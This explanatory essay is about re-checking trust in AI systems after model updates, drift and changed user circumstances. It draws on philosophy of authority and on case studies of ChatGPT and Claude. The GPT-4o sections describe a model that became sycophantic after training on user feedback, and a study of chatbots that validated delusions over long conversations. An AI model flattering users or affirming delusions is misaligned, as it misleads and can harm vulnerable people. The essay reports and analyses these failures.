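# Re-establishing warranted trust in AI after model updates, drift and changed circumstances

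## Why a good track record can stop counting

People and institutions mostly rely on AI systems because those systems have served them well before. A hospital keeps a prediction tool that has flagged the right patients, a company keeps a language model that has written working code, and neither rechecks every answer. People rely on doctors and accountants in much the same way. Relying on past performance is harder with AI because the system behind a familiar name can change overnight, sometimes without any announcement, and the circumstances in which it did well can change too. Computer scientists, philosophers and regulators have therefore begun to ask when, how and how often users should recheck an AI system.

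Suppose a freelance translator has asked the same AI assistant about her taxes for a year. She followed its answers on which expenses to deduct and how much to set aside each quarter. Her returns went through, and an accountant who checked one of them found no errors. In January she opens the same app and asks whether she can deduct a new computer. The past year gives her reason to feel confident, but the company may have replaced the model over the holidays, the tax rules may have changed on 1 January, and she may have taken on her first employee in December.

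*Reliance* means acting on an AI system's output without working out the answer oneself. This is a behaviour, and *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) allows that it can occur with little or no trust. A *track record* is the set of past results from which someone infers that a system is reliable. *Warranted trust* is reliance backed by evidence that the system is good enough at this task, for this user, now.

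*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives a stricter, causal definition of warranted trust. A person's trust is warranted when the system's actual ability to do the job causes it. The paper proposes testing this by making the system worse or better and checking whether the trust changes. If a polished interface won the user's trust, that trust will stay the same when accuracy falls. An unannounced change runs this test by accident. Suppose the assistant got worse in December and the translator is just as confident in January. Her confidence no longer matches the ability that produced it, although she has done nothing careless and was right to trust the assistant before. Enough bad answers would eventually lower her confidence, and a large part of the practical problem is how many that takes and how bad they are.

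### From past results to present reliability

Written out, the translator's reasoning is short. The assistant has answered her tax questions well for a year, so it will probably answer this one well. That step needs three premises:

- **Same system.** Whatever answers her today is, in the respects that matter, what answered her last year.
- **Same kind of task.** Today's question resembles the ones on which the assistant did well, and the facts that settle it have not moved.
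- **Same kind of user.** She still needs what she needed then, and a mistake would still cost her about as much.

A *stale record* is a track record earned under conditions that no longer hold, so at least one of these premises has failed. It differs from a record that was never any good. Jacovi and colleagues compare trust from past behaviour to trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. They argue that such trust is really trust in the evaluation, which means trusting that the data are representative, that conditions stay roughly constant, and that the measure captures what the user cares about. The translator judged by whether her returns were accepted. A tax office accepts plenty of wrong returns without looking at them, so her evidence was weaker than it seemed, even in the good year.

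A thousand good answers from last year measure last year's accuracy more precisely than a hundred do, but they don't show whether the system has changed since. Suppose a user knows that the assistant used to be right 95% of the time, and there is a one-in-five chance that a change has cut this to 70%. Her best estimate of its accuracy today is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%, or 90%. Doubling the number of old answers would not change that estimate. To update it, she needs *re-validation*, meaning fresh evidence that the system is still reliable enough for her to use.

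Nearly every AI system in use changes in some respect, so it is not obvious when it still counts as the same system. On one strict view of artefacts, a thing stays the same only while its physical make-up does, so no system would remain the same after an update. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes a looser criterion. A changed system is still the same one if it performs the same function, has the same requirements (accuracy above 90%, say) and meets them to a compatible degree. In Ferrario's toy example, a system has level 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, level 0.5 between 70% and 90%, and level 0 below that. A model whose accuracy drops from 97% to 92% after retraining therefore stays at level 1, while a drop to 85% would move it to level 0.5.

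This seems the right notion of sameness for the translator, though an awkward one. The name on the screen and the version number are at best clues to whether she is dealing with the same assistant. By Ferrario's criterion, finding out involves checking how well it now performs, so she can't first establish that it is the same and then conclude that it is reliable, as she would like to.

### Four things that can change

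- **The model.** The provider retrains it, replaces it, or compresses it so that it runs more cheaply.
- **The surrounding software.** This is everything between the user and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model): the provider's standing instructions, settings, memory, safety filters, servers, and the routing that decides which of several models answers a question.
- **The world the task is about.** Parliament rewrites the tax code, and an answer that was correct in December is wrong in January.
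- **The user's own situation or stakes.** The translator hires someone, moves abroad, or asks about a sum ten times as large.

Relying on a good track record means assuming that the system, the task and the user are still the same. The system may not be the same after a change to the model or its surrounding software. The task may not be the same after a change in the world, nor the user after a change in their life or stakes. Researchers call a change over time in a system's behaviour or accuracy *drift*, whether the system or the world has changed.

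The translator can normally see changes in her own situation, and changes in the world when they make the news, but she can seldom see changes to the model or the software around it. A change to a system that its users are not told about is called a *silent update*. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to their own models disclose to outsiders. All nine gave programmers version identifiers containing a date or number. Five documented a way to request a *pinned version*, a dated version that the provider promises to keep serving unchanged. Only two published a central list of which dated version each general product name currently points to. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024.

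None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. The surrounding software is even more hidden. No company disclosed in its responses which route a question had taken, and outsiders cannot inspect the standing instructions in use. These findings are about disclosure and don't establish how often providers make unannounced changes or how often users are worse off as a result. They also concern programmers, who see more than the translator does. In a consumer app, she may see only a product name.

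People can also notice a change without seeing that it matters. The translator knows she has hired someone, but she may not connect this with how far she should trust an app. Changes in the world can be so gradual that nobody notices them for a while. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) starts from the fact that machine-learning systems lose accuracy through *dataset shift*, which happens when the cases a system is used on come to differ from the cases it learned from, even if nobody has changed the system.

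For that reason, freezing everything is a poor general remedy. Pinning a version protects the translator against a new model, but it doesn't help with her new employee, and it leaves her with a model that may know only last year's tax code. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) rules out halting updates because an unchanged system stops fitting conditions that keep changing.

They also point out that a count of right and wrong answers leaves out what people learn over a year of use, including what outputs to expect, when to trust them and how to read the warnings. The translator may have learned that her assistant is reliable on deductions but less so on foreign income. Knowing this can be more useful than knowing its average accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, but whose correct answers cluster in recognizable cases.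 A user who can recognize those cases can trust the model there and ignore it elsewhere.

After an update, users' understanding of a system's strengths and weaknesses may be wrong, even if its overall accuracy has improved. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. Announcing that something has changed helps, but it does not tell users what the system's strengths and weaknesses are now.

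### When following an adviser is justified

Besides asking whether the assistant is still as good as it was, the translator can ask whether she does better with it than without it. In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher of law Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to that of another. His well-known answer, the *normal justification thesis*, was meant for governments. It holds that deference is justified when following the adviser makes a person conform better to her own reasons than deciding alone would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the thesis in full.

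The standard is the translator's own reasons, which are to pay what she owes, to pay no more than that, and to spend her evenings on something else. If following the assistant serves these reasons better than studying the tax code herself, then under the thesis she has reason to follow it. The justification depends on the person and the question. It may hold for her but not for a tax lawyer, and for deductions but not for which country to live in. Raz adds an *independence condition*, which exempts matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. The encyclopedia's example is choosing a present for a parent. A friend might choose better, but choosing it oneself may still be more important.

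The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that the thesis isn't enough to establish authority. A client may well do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but she isn't accountable to the adviser if she ignores them, so the adviser has no real authority over her. Raz replied that a duty to follow directives can exist without anyone having a right to demand it. Darwall's objection is serious for a theory of government but matters little for an AI adviser, since the translator owes her app no obedience anyway. She needs only Raz's narrower idea of when following is sensible.

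Raz also holds that a directive *replaces* a person's own weighing of reasons rather than adding one more reason to it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Ideally, the board has already considered the reasons for and against the toys. A member who accepts the board's authority does not reconsider the matter each time she has a toy with her.

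One argument for replacement is that if an adviser reliably outperforms someone, any compromise between its judgment and hers risks making her less accurate. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this argument to AI systems. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that in March the assistant is right on 95% of the translator's questions and she, working alone, is right on 80%. If she overrules it at random in half of the cases where they disagree, she is right 87.5% of the time, which is 7.5 points lower than if she always followed it.

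Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls to 70% by June. Following it would then give her 70%, while working alone would still give her 80%. The thesis supported deference in March but counts against it in June, even though neither she nor anything on her screen has changed. The thesis is about how well she would do by following this adviser now, and last year's results are only evidence of that. Lange borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, under which an adviser is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, *at a particular time*.

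A translator who has stopped working out her own answers no longer finds the disagreements that might have alerted her to the drop. The stronger the case in March for replacing her own reasoning with the system's output, the less likely she is to notice the drop in June. Lange rejects full replacement, partly because it can leave people uncritical, and would have users give an AI system's output heavy weight alongside their own reasons. He lists four occasions for withholding deference: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly missed. A silent update is not one of them and would justify withholding deference only through the errors it causes, although Lange also asks users to keep assessing reliability. Placani raises the further difficulty of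 whether users can know, at a given moment, that Raz's condition holds.

### Two ways to go wrong

One mistake is to keep trusting a track record that is out of date. Users then accept wrong answers as confidently as they accepted right ones, and are harmed as a result. The translator, for example, pays too little tax and finds out when the tax office writes. Because one update can reach all of a provider's customers at once, many people may make the same mistake in the same week, even if none of them is careless.

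The opposite mistake is to check so much that relying on the AI is no longer worthwhile. If the assistant saves the translator forty minutes on a question and she spends thirty confirming the answer, she saves only ten. She may also end up with worse answers, because if her judgment is weaker than the assistant's, she will sometimes overrule it when it is right. In the standard terms, which Jacovi and colleagues use, trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness leads to *misuse*, and trust that falls short of it leads to *disuse*. Where the system really is better than the alternative, disuse leads to more wrong diagnoses and more wrong tax returns, even though it seems prudent.

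Providers face a similar choice when they decide what to announce. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that silence undermines justified reliance, but that reporting every change would flood users with trivial notices and disrupt their work. They want providers to disclose changes that pass some threshold of relevance to the user. This is sensible, but a provider cannot easily know that the translator has hired someone, so she still has to watch for some changes herself.

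How much checking is worthwhile depends on how quickly a record goes stale, how much harm a wrong answer does and how much effort a check takes. Engineers already weigh these factors when they schedule the calibration of measuring instruments. People who rely on habit will probably check too little after a good year. A check takes half an hour of the translator's evening whether or not anything has changed, while a stale record does her no harm until the letter arrives.

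## ChatGPT changing under an unchanged name, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI has replaced or retrained the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT many times, often without changing the name that users see. Three of these changes are unusually well documented. Academics measured one in 2023, OpenAI explained another in the spring of 2025, and a team led from Princeton came across a third that autumn. In two of the cases, much of what changed was how the system tended to respond, which matters a good deal to people who had built something that relied on those tendencies. In the last case, the system had improved, so earlier distrust of it was out of date.

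### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By July 2023 many enthusiasts were convinced from using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, that it had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the matter to a test. OpenAI offered programmers two dated versions each of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, one from March and one from June. The three computer scientists gave the same questions to all four, with the setting for randomness turned low, and scored the answers on eight tasks. These are the figures from their revision of October 2023:

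| Task | What they counted | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct answers | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct answers | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answers | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Questions answered | 97.6% to 22.1% | Up 2 points |
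| Questions that need several look-ups in Wikipedia | Exact matches | 1.2% to 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code that ran as delivered and passed the tests | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% to 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact matches | Up about 2 points | Up about 2 points |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, again and again, eventually gives 1.)

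All four versions are long obsolete, so the figures don't show what ChatGPT can do today. GPT-4's scores fell on some tasks and rose on others, and GPT-3.5's often moved the opposite way, so even at the time the figures didn't show a general decline. A lower score on sensitive questions was arguably an improvement, since the researchers had picked questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly.

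Individual answers also changed more than the overall scores show. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So between 4 and 8 questions in every hundred went from right to wrong, while up to 4 went from wrong to right. A medical student who had learned which topics GPT-4 was good at would have had to relearn some of that.

Some of this could be chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of answers changed between March and June. This check covers only one model on one task, but it is simple, and few people who complain that a chatbot has changed have done it.

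### Changed habits and lost ability

In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The result led to headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported along with the figures. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a system would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no".

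Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that this was roughly what had happened. They distinguished a model's *capability*, what it can do, from its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. On their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, largely shapes behaviour, and companies do it regularly. A model's behaviour should therefore shift from version to version while its capabilities stay much the same.

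To check, they gave the four versions 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither was any good at the task. The March version wrote out what looked like a method, listing every number it would need to divide by, but then answered without doing the divisions. GPT-4's usual guess had changed from prime to composite between March and June.

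Chen and colleagues responded by adding 500 composites, and the March version still did much better, at 84.0% to 51.1%. Differences in how the two teams chose their composites probably explain much of the conflict. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, which makes them easy to recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The tests suggest that the March version could recognize easy composites and guessed "prime" for the hard ones. Accuracy did drop after the March version, but by much less than the headlines reported.

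The happy number results are harder to dismiss. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version to think step by step, it wrote about 2,160 characters per answer and scored 83.6%. Without that request it scored 27.0%, so writing out the steps evidently helped. The June version did not write out the steps when asked. Its answers averaged ten characters, and it scored 35.2%. It may have lost the ability to work through the steps, or only the tendency to do so when asked. Showing that the ability was gone would require trying many other ways of asking and failing with all of them. Chen and colleagues tried two, which is too few to tell which of these happened.

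Whether GPT-4 got better or worse hardly matters to many users, because an update can break their tools either way. A tool built in March 2023 that sent coding problems to GPT-4 and ran whatever came back would have worked on 26 of the 50 test problems in March and 5 in June. The June version had begun to wrap its code in the punctuation marks that chat windows use to format code, and a computer cannot run those marks. Once Chen and colleagues removed them, the June version solved 35 problems and the March version still solved 26, so GPT-4 had become better at programming even though the tool had almost stopped working.

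A person reading the answers on a screen would have seen an improvement, if anything. Similarly, one of the paper's instruction-following tests asked for a yes or no answer in square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalized the answer. A human reader would scarcely notice the capital letter, but a program looking for an exact match would fail almost every time.

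The change could also help users. GPT-4 scored close to zero on the Wikipedia questions in March, partly because the surrounding program could not read the format of its answers. In the paper's example, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the program reported an error.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept all this. They remark that frustrated users will find little comfort in hearing that the capability still exists but now needs a different prompt. The programmer's evidence was about how GPT-4 responded to a particular prompt, as read by a particular program. When the response to that prompt changes, the evidence is out of date, even if the model can still do the task with a different prompt.

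Users had been complaining for a couple of months, and they were right that something had changed, but they couldn't show what. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a rival explanation, popular among sceptics at the time, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the longer they use it. The developer Simon Willison (2023) leaned towards that view, and thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue. Chen and colleagues had better evidence than the users because OpenAI was still serving the March version, so they could test it alongside the June version. They published within weeks of the June version's release. OpenAI kept such versions available for only a few months, and after that nobody outside the company could have repeated the comparison.

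### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. The app had offered a model under that name for almost a year. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had not intended this. A week later it published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is the main source for what happened inside the company. The account is OpenAI's own version of events, and the company described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment.

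The fault arose from how OpenAI trains its models to converse. After pre-training, the company trains the model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves.

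The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer the answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

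The update passed most of its checks before launch. OpenAI ran it on standard sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

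Experienced OpenAI staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over these impressions, which it has since called the wrong decision.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the model's flattery. The update had trained the model to give answers that people like, and the test measured how much people liked them, so flattery would improve the result. The testers' unease was weaker evidence in that nobody could quantify it, but it was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users were pleased.

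Ordinary users have the same difficulty. Suppose the translator with the tax questions asks whether she can deduct a holiday during which she met one client for coffee, hoping the answer is yes. A sycophantic assistant gives her a warm, well-argued yes, and she counts it as another good experience. Most people judge an assistant largely by whether its answers seem helpful, and sycophantic answers can seem more helpful as they get worse. Checking more often in the same way would not help her. She would need a check that doesn't depend on her own satisfaction, such as asking an accountant, or testing the assistant with a few questions whose correct answers she already knows and doesn't like.

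OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that GPT-4o had lost any knowledge or skill. It may well have been able to state the rules on business travel as accurately as before, but someone taking advice is no better off with an adviser who knows the rules and tells them what they want to hear than with one who doesn't know the rules.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night it changed the model's *system prompt* (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and brought the whole episode to five days.

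OpenAI fixed this quickly, in large part because the fault was conspicuous and many people saw it. It also still had the previous version to go back to. Users of the app could do little except complain. If GPT-4o had become only slightly more inclined to agree with people, it would presumably have passed the same tests, and there might have been no outcry.

In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI listed better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Readers could tell from this that ChatGPT had changed, and they had good reason to think it had improved. OpenAI later admitted that the notes had included too little information, and that it hadn't announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle.

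It promised to do several things differently:

- It would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even where it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing, in some cases with volunteers from among its users.
- It would announce changes to ChatGPT's models whether or not they seemed subtle, and would include known limitations when it did so.

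Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, welcomed the second and compared it to a good engineering report after an outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was following the automated tests and A/B tests over the testers' judgment. He also thought users might finally get proper release notes.

### How OpenAI announces changes in 2026

OpenAI's release notes have become more specific. In August 2024, the *Model Release Notes* introduced a new GPT-4o with a joke about bug fixes and an admission that OpenAI could not yet say exactly how the model's responses differed. The 2026 entries are dated and usually name the model, the plans affected and the kind of change, including changes of tone. For example, on 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering, according to the copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The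 change applied to users who were on the free and cheapest plans or not signed in. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it affected only the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

In November 2026, two people could both be using "GPT-6" and only one of them would have the less flattering version. They were already using different models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explained on 7 October that GPT-6 in the chat window meant GPT-6 Sol on the Plus and Pro plans and GPT-6 Luna on the free plan, while a further option on Pro used GPT-6 Astra. A friend's good experience with GPT-6 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds of how well it will work for someone else.

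Anyone who wants to keep up with these changes has to read more than one page. The general ChatGPT notes have no entry for the change of tone on 29 October, and the *Model Release Notes* have none for 6 August 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol without changing its name. OpenAI's post on that update (2026) was much more informative than a release note, and explained that the model would now correct users when agreeing would not help them. On test questions about finance, medicine and law, OpenAI found that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. The *Model Release Notes* also leave out a change in June 2026, which Android Authority covered in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*.

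OpenAI now gives notice, typically 30 or 90 days, before it withdraws a model from ChatGPT. When it changed the default model in May 2026, paying users could keep the old one for three months (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). The overlap lets them compare the two models on their own questions, as Chen and colleagues did, though few are likely to do so.

A company can announce only the changes it knows about. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models, GPT-5.2 Thinking, spends on a question at the Standard and Light settings. It accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, which people choose when they want more careful answers. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and disclosed both changes in the notes that day. For 25 days, Extended users had been getting less thinking time than before, with no on-screen notice.

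The notes have improved, and OpenAI has kept a good part of its promise about announcements. It has been less good at keeping the part about known limitations. Most entries describe an improvement in a sentence or two and don't mention anything the new version does worse.

### One endpoint in August and October 2025

In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported cases in which long conversations with chatbots seemed to have fed people's delusions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how ChatGPT behaves in such conversations. Most researchers test models through the *API*, the channel programs use to send questions to a model, because it lets them automate the work. Kirgis and colleagues also used the ordinary chat window, where most of the conversations that worried people took place.

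They began with 14 opening prompts from an existing test called Spiral-Bench. Some came from imaginary users in the early stages of mania, some from people drawn to conspiracy theories about vaccines or the weather, and others from people with vague scientific theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user and was instructed to be trusting and let itself be led. Each prompt opened four 20-turn conversations, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5 through the API, and one with each in the chat window, for a total of 56. Research assistants copied every message in the chat window conversations across by hand.

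Two research assistants then graded each of ChatGPT's replies for eight behaviours, and so did GPT-5. Four were good, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four were bad, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3. A system's score is the total strength per turn, averaged over its conversations.

The human graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 across the separate behaviours, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0.52 when the researchers grouped the behaviours into good and bad. The correlation for "harmful advice" was below 0.1, so we can learn almost nothing from the scores in that category. The graders agreed most, at about 0.68, on whether ChatGPT had referred the user to outside help.

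#### The chat window and the API

OpenAI describes the two API names that Kirgis and colleagues used as leading to the models currently in ChatGPT, so one would expect the two channels to give similar results. For GPT-4o they didn't:

| System | Bad behaviours: average score per turn (standard error) | Good behaviours: average score per turn (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
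| GPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

The standard error is a rough measure of how far an average might be off by chance. For GPT-4o, the gap between the channels in bad behaviour is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, which would be unusual if the channels were the same. For GPT-5 the figure is 0.4, which is no evidence of a gap, and for good behaviour it is about 1.8, which is suggestive at most. The finding that the two channels differ therefore rests mainly on GPT-4o.

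Differences in the software around the model could cause such a gap even if the underlying model is identical. ChatGPT's chat window may come with different standing instructions, tools and safety filters. OpenAI had also begun to redirect some sensitive conversations to other models, which may not happen through the API. A researcher who tests the API is using a different system from a teenager who types into the app, so the researcher's results may not apply to the app.

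The length of a check matters too, because someone who tried GPT-4o with two or three messages would have come away reassured. GPT-4o in the chat window suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, whereas GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that GPT-4o spent the first five turns calming the user down and began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh.

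#### The reversal

The August figures come from Spiral-Bench, which its creator Samuel Paech, a co-author of the paper, had run through the API shortly after GPT-5 came out. Kirgis and colleagues took the results for their 14 openings and compared them with their own API tests from early October, using GPT-5's grades for both dates.

In August the GPT-5 endpoint, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, under the same name, it showed more good than bad, by a margin that the paper puts at the same order of magnitude. The human graders, who saw only the October conversations, also found more good than bad, but by a smaller margin of about 2.6 to 1.

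Having one model grade another is a limited problem here because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a grader's biases largely cancel out when the same grader judges a system before and after a change. The GPT-4o endpoint's scores barely moved between August and October. If a difference in how the two teams ran the test had caused the reversal, those scores would probably have shifted too.

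A plausible explanation, which Kirgis and colleagues do not discuss, is an update to GPT-5 Instant, the version used in quick conversations. OpenAI announced it in its *Model Release Notes* on 3 October 2025, saying it would help the model recognize distress, calm conversations down and direct people to crisis services. In the October tests, the GPT-5 endpoint's two highest-scoring good behaviours were calming the conversation and suggesting help, which matches the update's aims. The timing also fits, but the paper dates its tests only to "early October", and the note describes a rollout in ChatGPT without mentioning the API, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that this update was the cause.

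If it was, the change was neither silent nor a breach of OpenAI's promises. A name ending in "latest" is meant to point to newer versions over time. OpenAI did the same thing in February 2026, when it put an updated GPT-5.2 Instant behind the name `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*, 2026). Programmers who need stability can choose a pinned version where one exists, but people using the chat window get whatever is current.

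This case is unusual because the system improved. Anyone who concluded from the August results that GPT-5 was dangerous for a vulnerable relative had good grounds, but by October those grounds had weakened considerably. Most discussion of stale records is about people who keep trusting a system that has got worse. People can also keep avoiding a system that has improved, and they are less likely to find out because they seldom recheck what they have stopped using. The improvement does not show that GPT-5 was safe, since in the chat window it still flattered the simulated user nearly once per turn on average.

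A safety test result with a date on it is still informative, but it can't replace a test of the current version. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing models for safety is "practically for naught" when the system can differ so much the next day. One of their two endpoints hardly changed in two months, and their finding that GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o in the chat window was presumably of some use to people choosing between them that autumn.

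With only 14 conversations per system, one for each opening, the sample is also too small to support detailed conclusions. The simulated user was not modelled on real conversations, and 20 turns is far shorter than many of the sessions that ended badly. The researchers also switched off ChatGPT's memory of past chats, a feature they suspect makes matters worse. Even so, a tenfold difference that reverses is hard to attribute to chance, though the study would have missed a shift of 10% or 20%.

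Kaplan also criticizes both Kirgis and colleagues and Chen and colleagues for not stating how small a change their studies could have detected. Chen and colleagues at least tested the same version twice, while Kirgis and colleagues have no repeat run from the same week to show how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Statisticians have since developed more careful tests for whether a model has changed.

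Nobody in this study saw the reversal for about two months, and the paper reporting it came out only in 2026. The team noticed the change without looking for a particular update, because Paech had kept the August results for each prompt and they asked the same questions again. With only the October conversations, they would have assumed GPT-5 had always behaved well.

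## Claude's quality losses in 2025 and 2026, when the model itself was unchanged

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied, in a statement that Willison reproduced, that the model file never changed and that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded it and ran the same software. He said Anthropic did not see anywhere that drift could occur.

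In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, Claude gave many people worse answers for weeks although its weights did not change. Anthropic published an engineering report after each episode, and together the reports trace the problems to six places outside the weights. These are the company's own accounts, but they are detailed and often unflattering, and nobody outside Anthropic could have written them.

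Software adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation to the user's question, then sends everything to a server. The server uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and more software picks one. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete. A mistake at any stage can make the answer worse. The mistakes were on Anthropic's servers in 2025 and in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, in 2026.

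### Three server faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, which would let the model take in a million tokens at once. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) repeats this figure.

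The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. As a result, some people got one poor answer after another while most got none. If the errors had been random, someone who sent 100 messages in early August would have expected about one poor answer and probably forgotten it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% of the total on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

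On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The compiler error surfaced at about the same time. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens before choosing among them. Such a method may miss a few unlikely candidates, which does little harm. But an error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes caused the method to lose the most probable token. For example, the model might correctly rank "Paris" first for the capital of France, but the software could drop it and choose from the remaining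 tokens.

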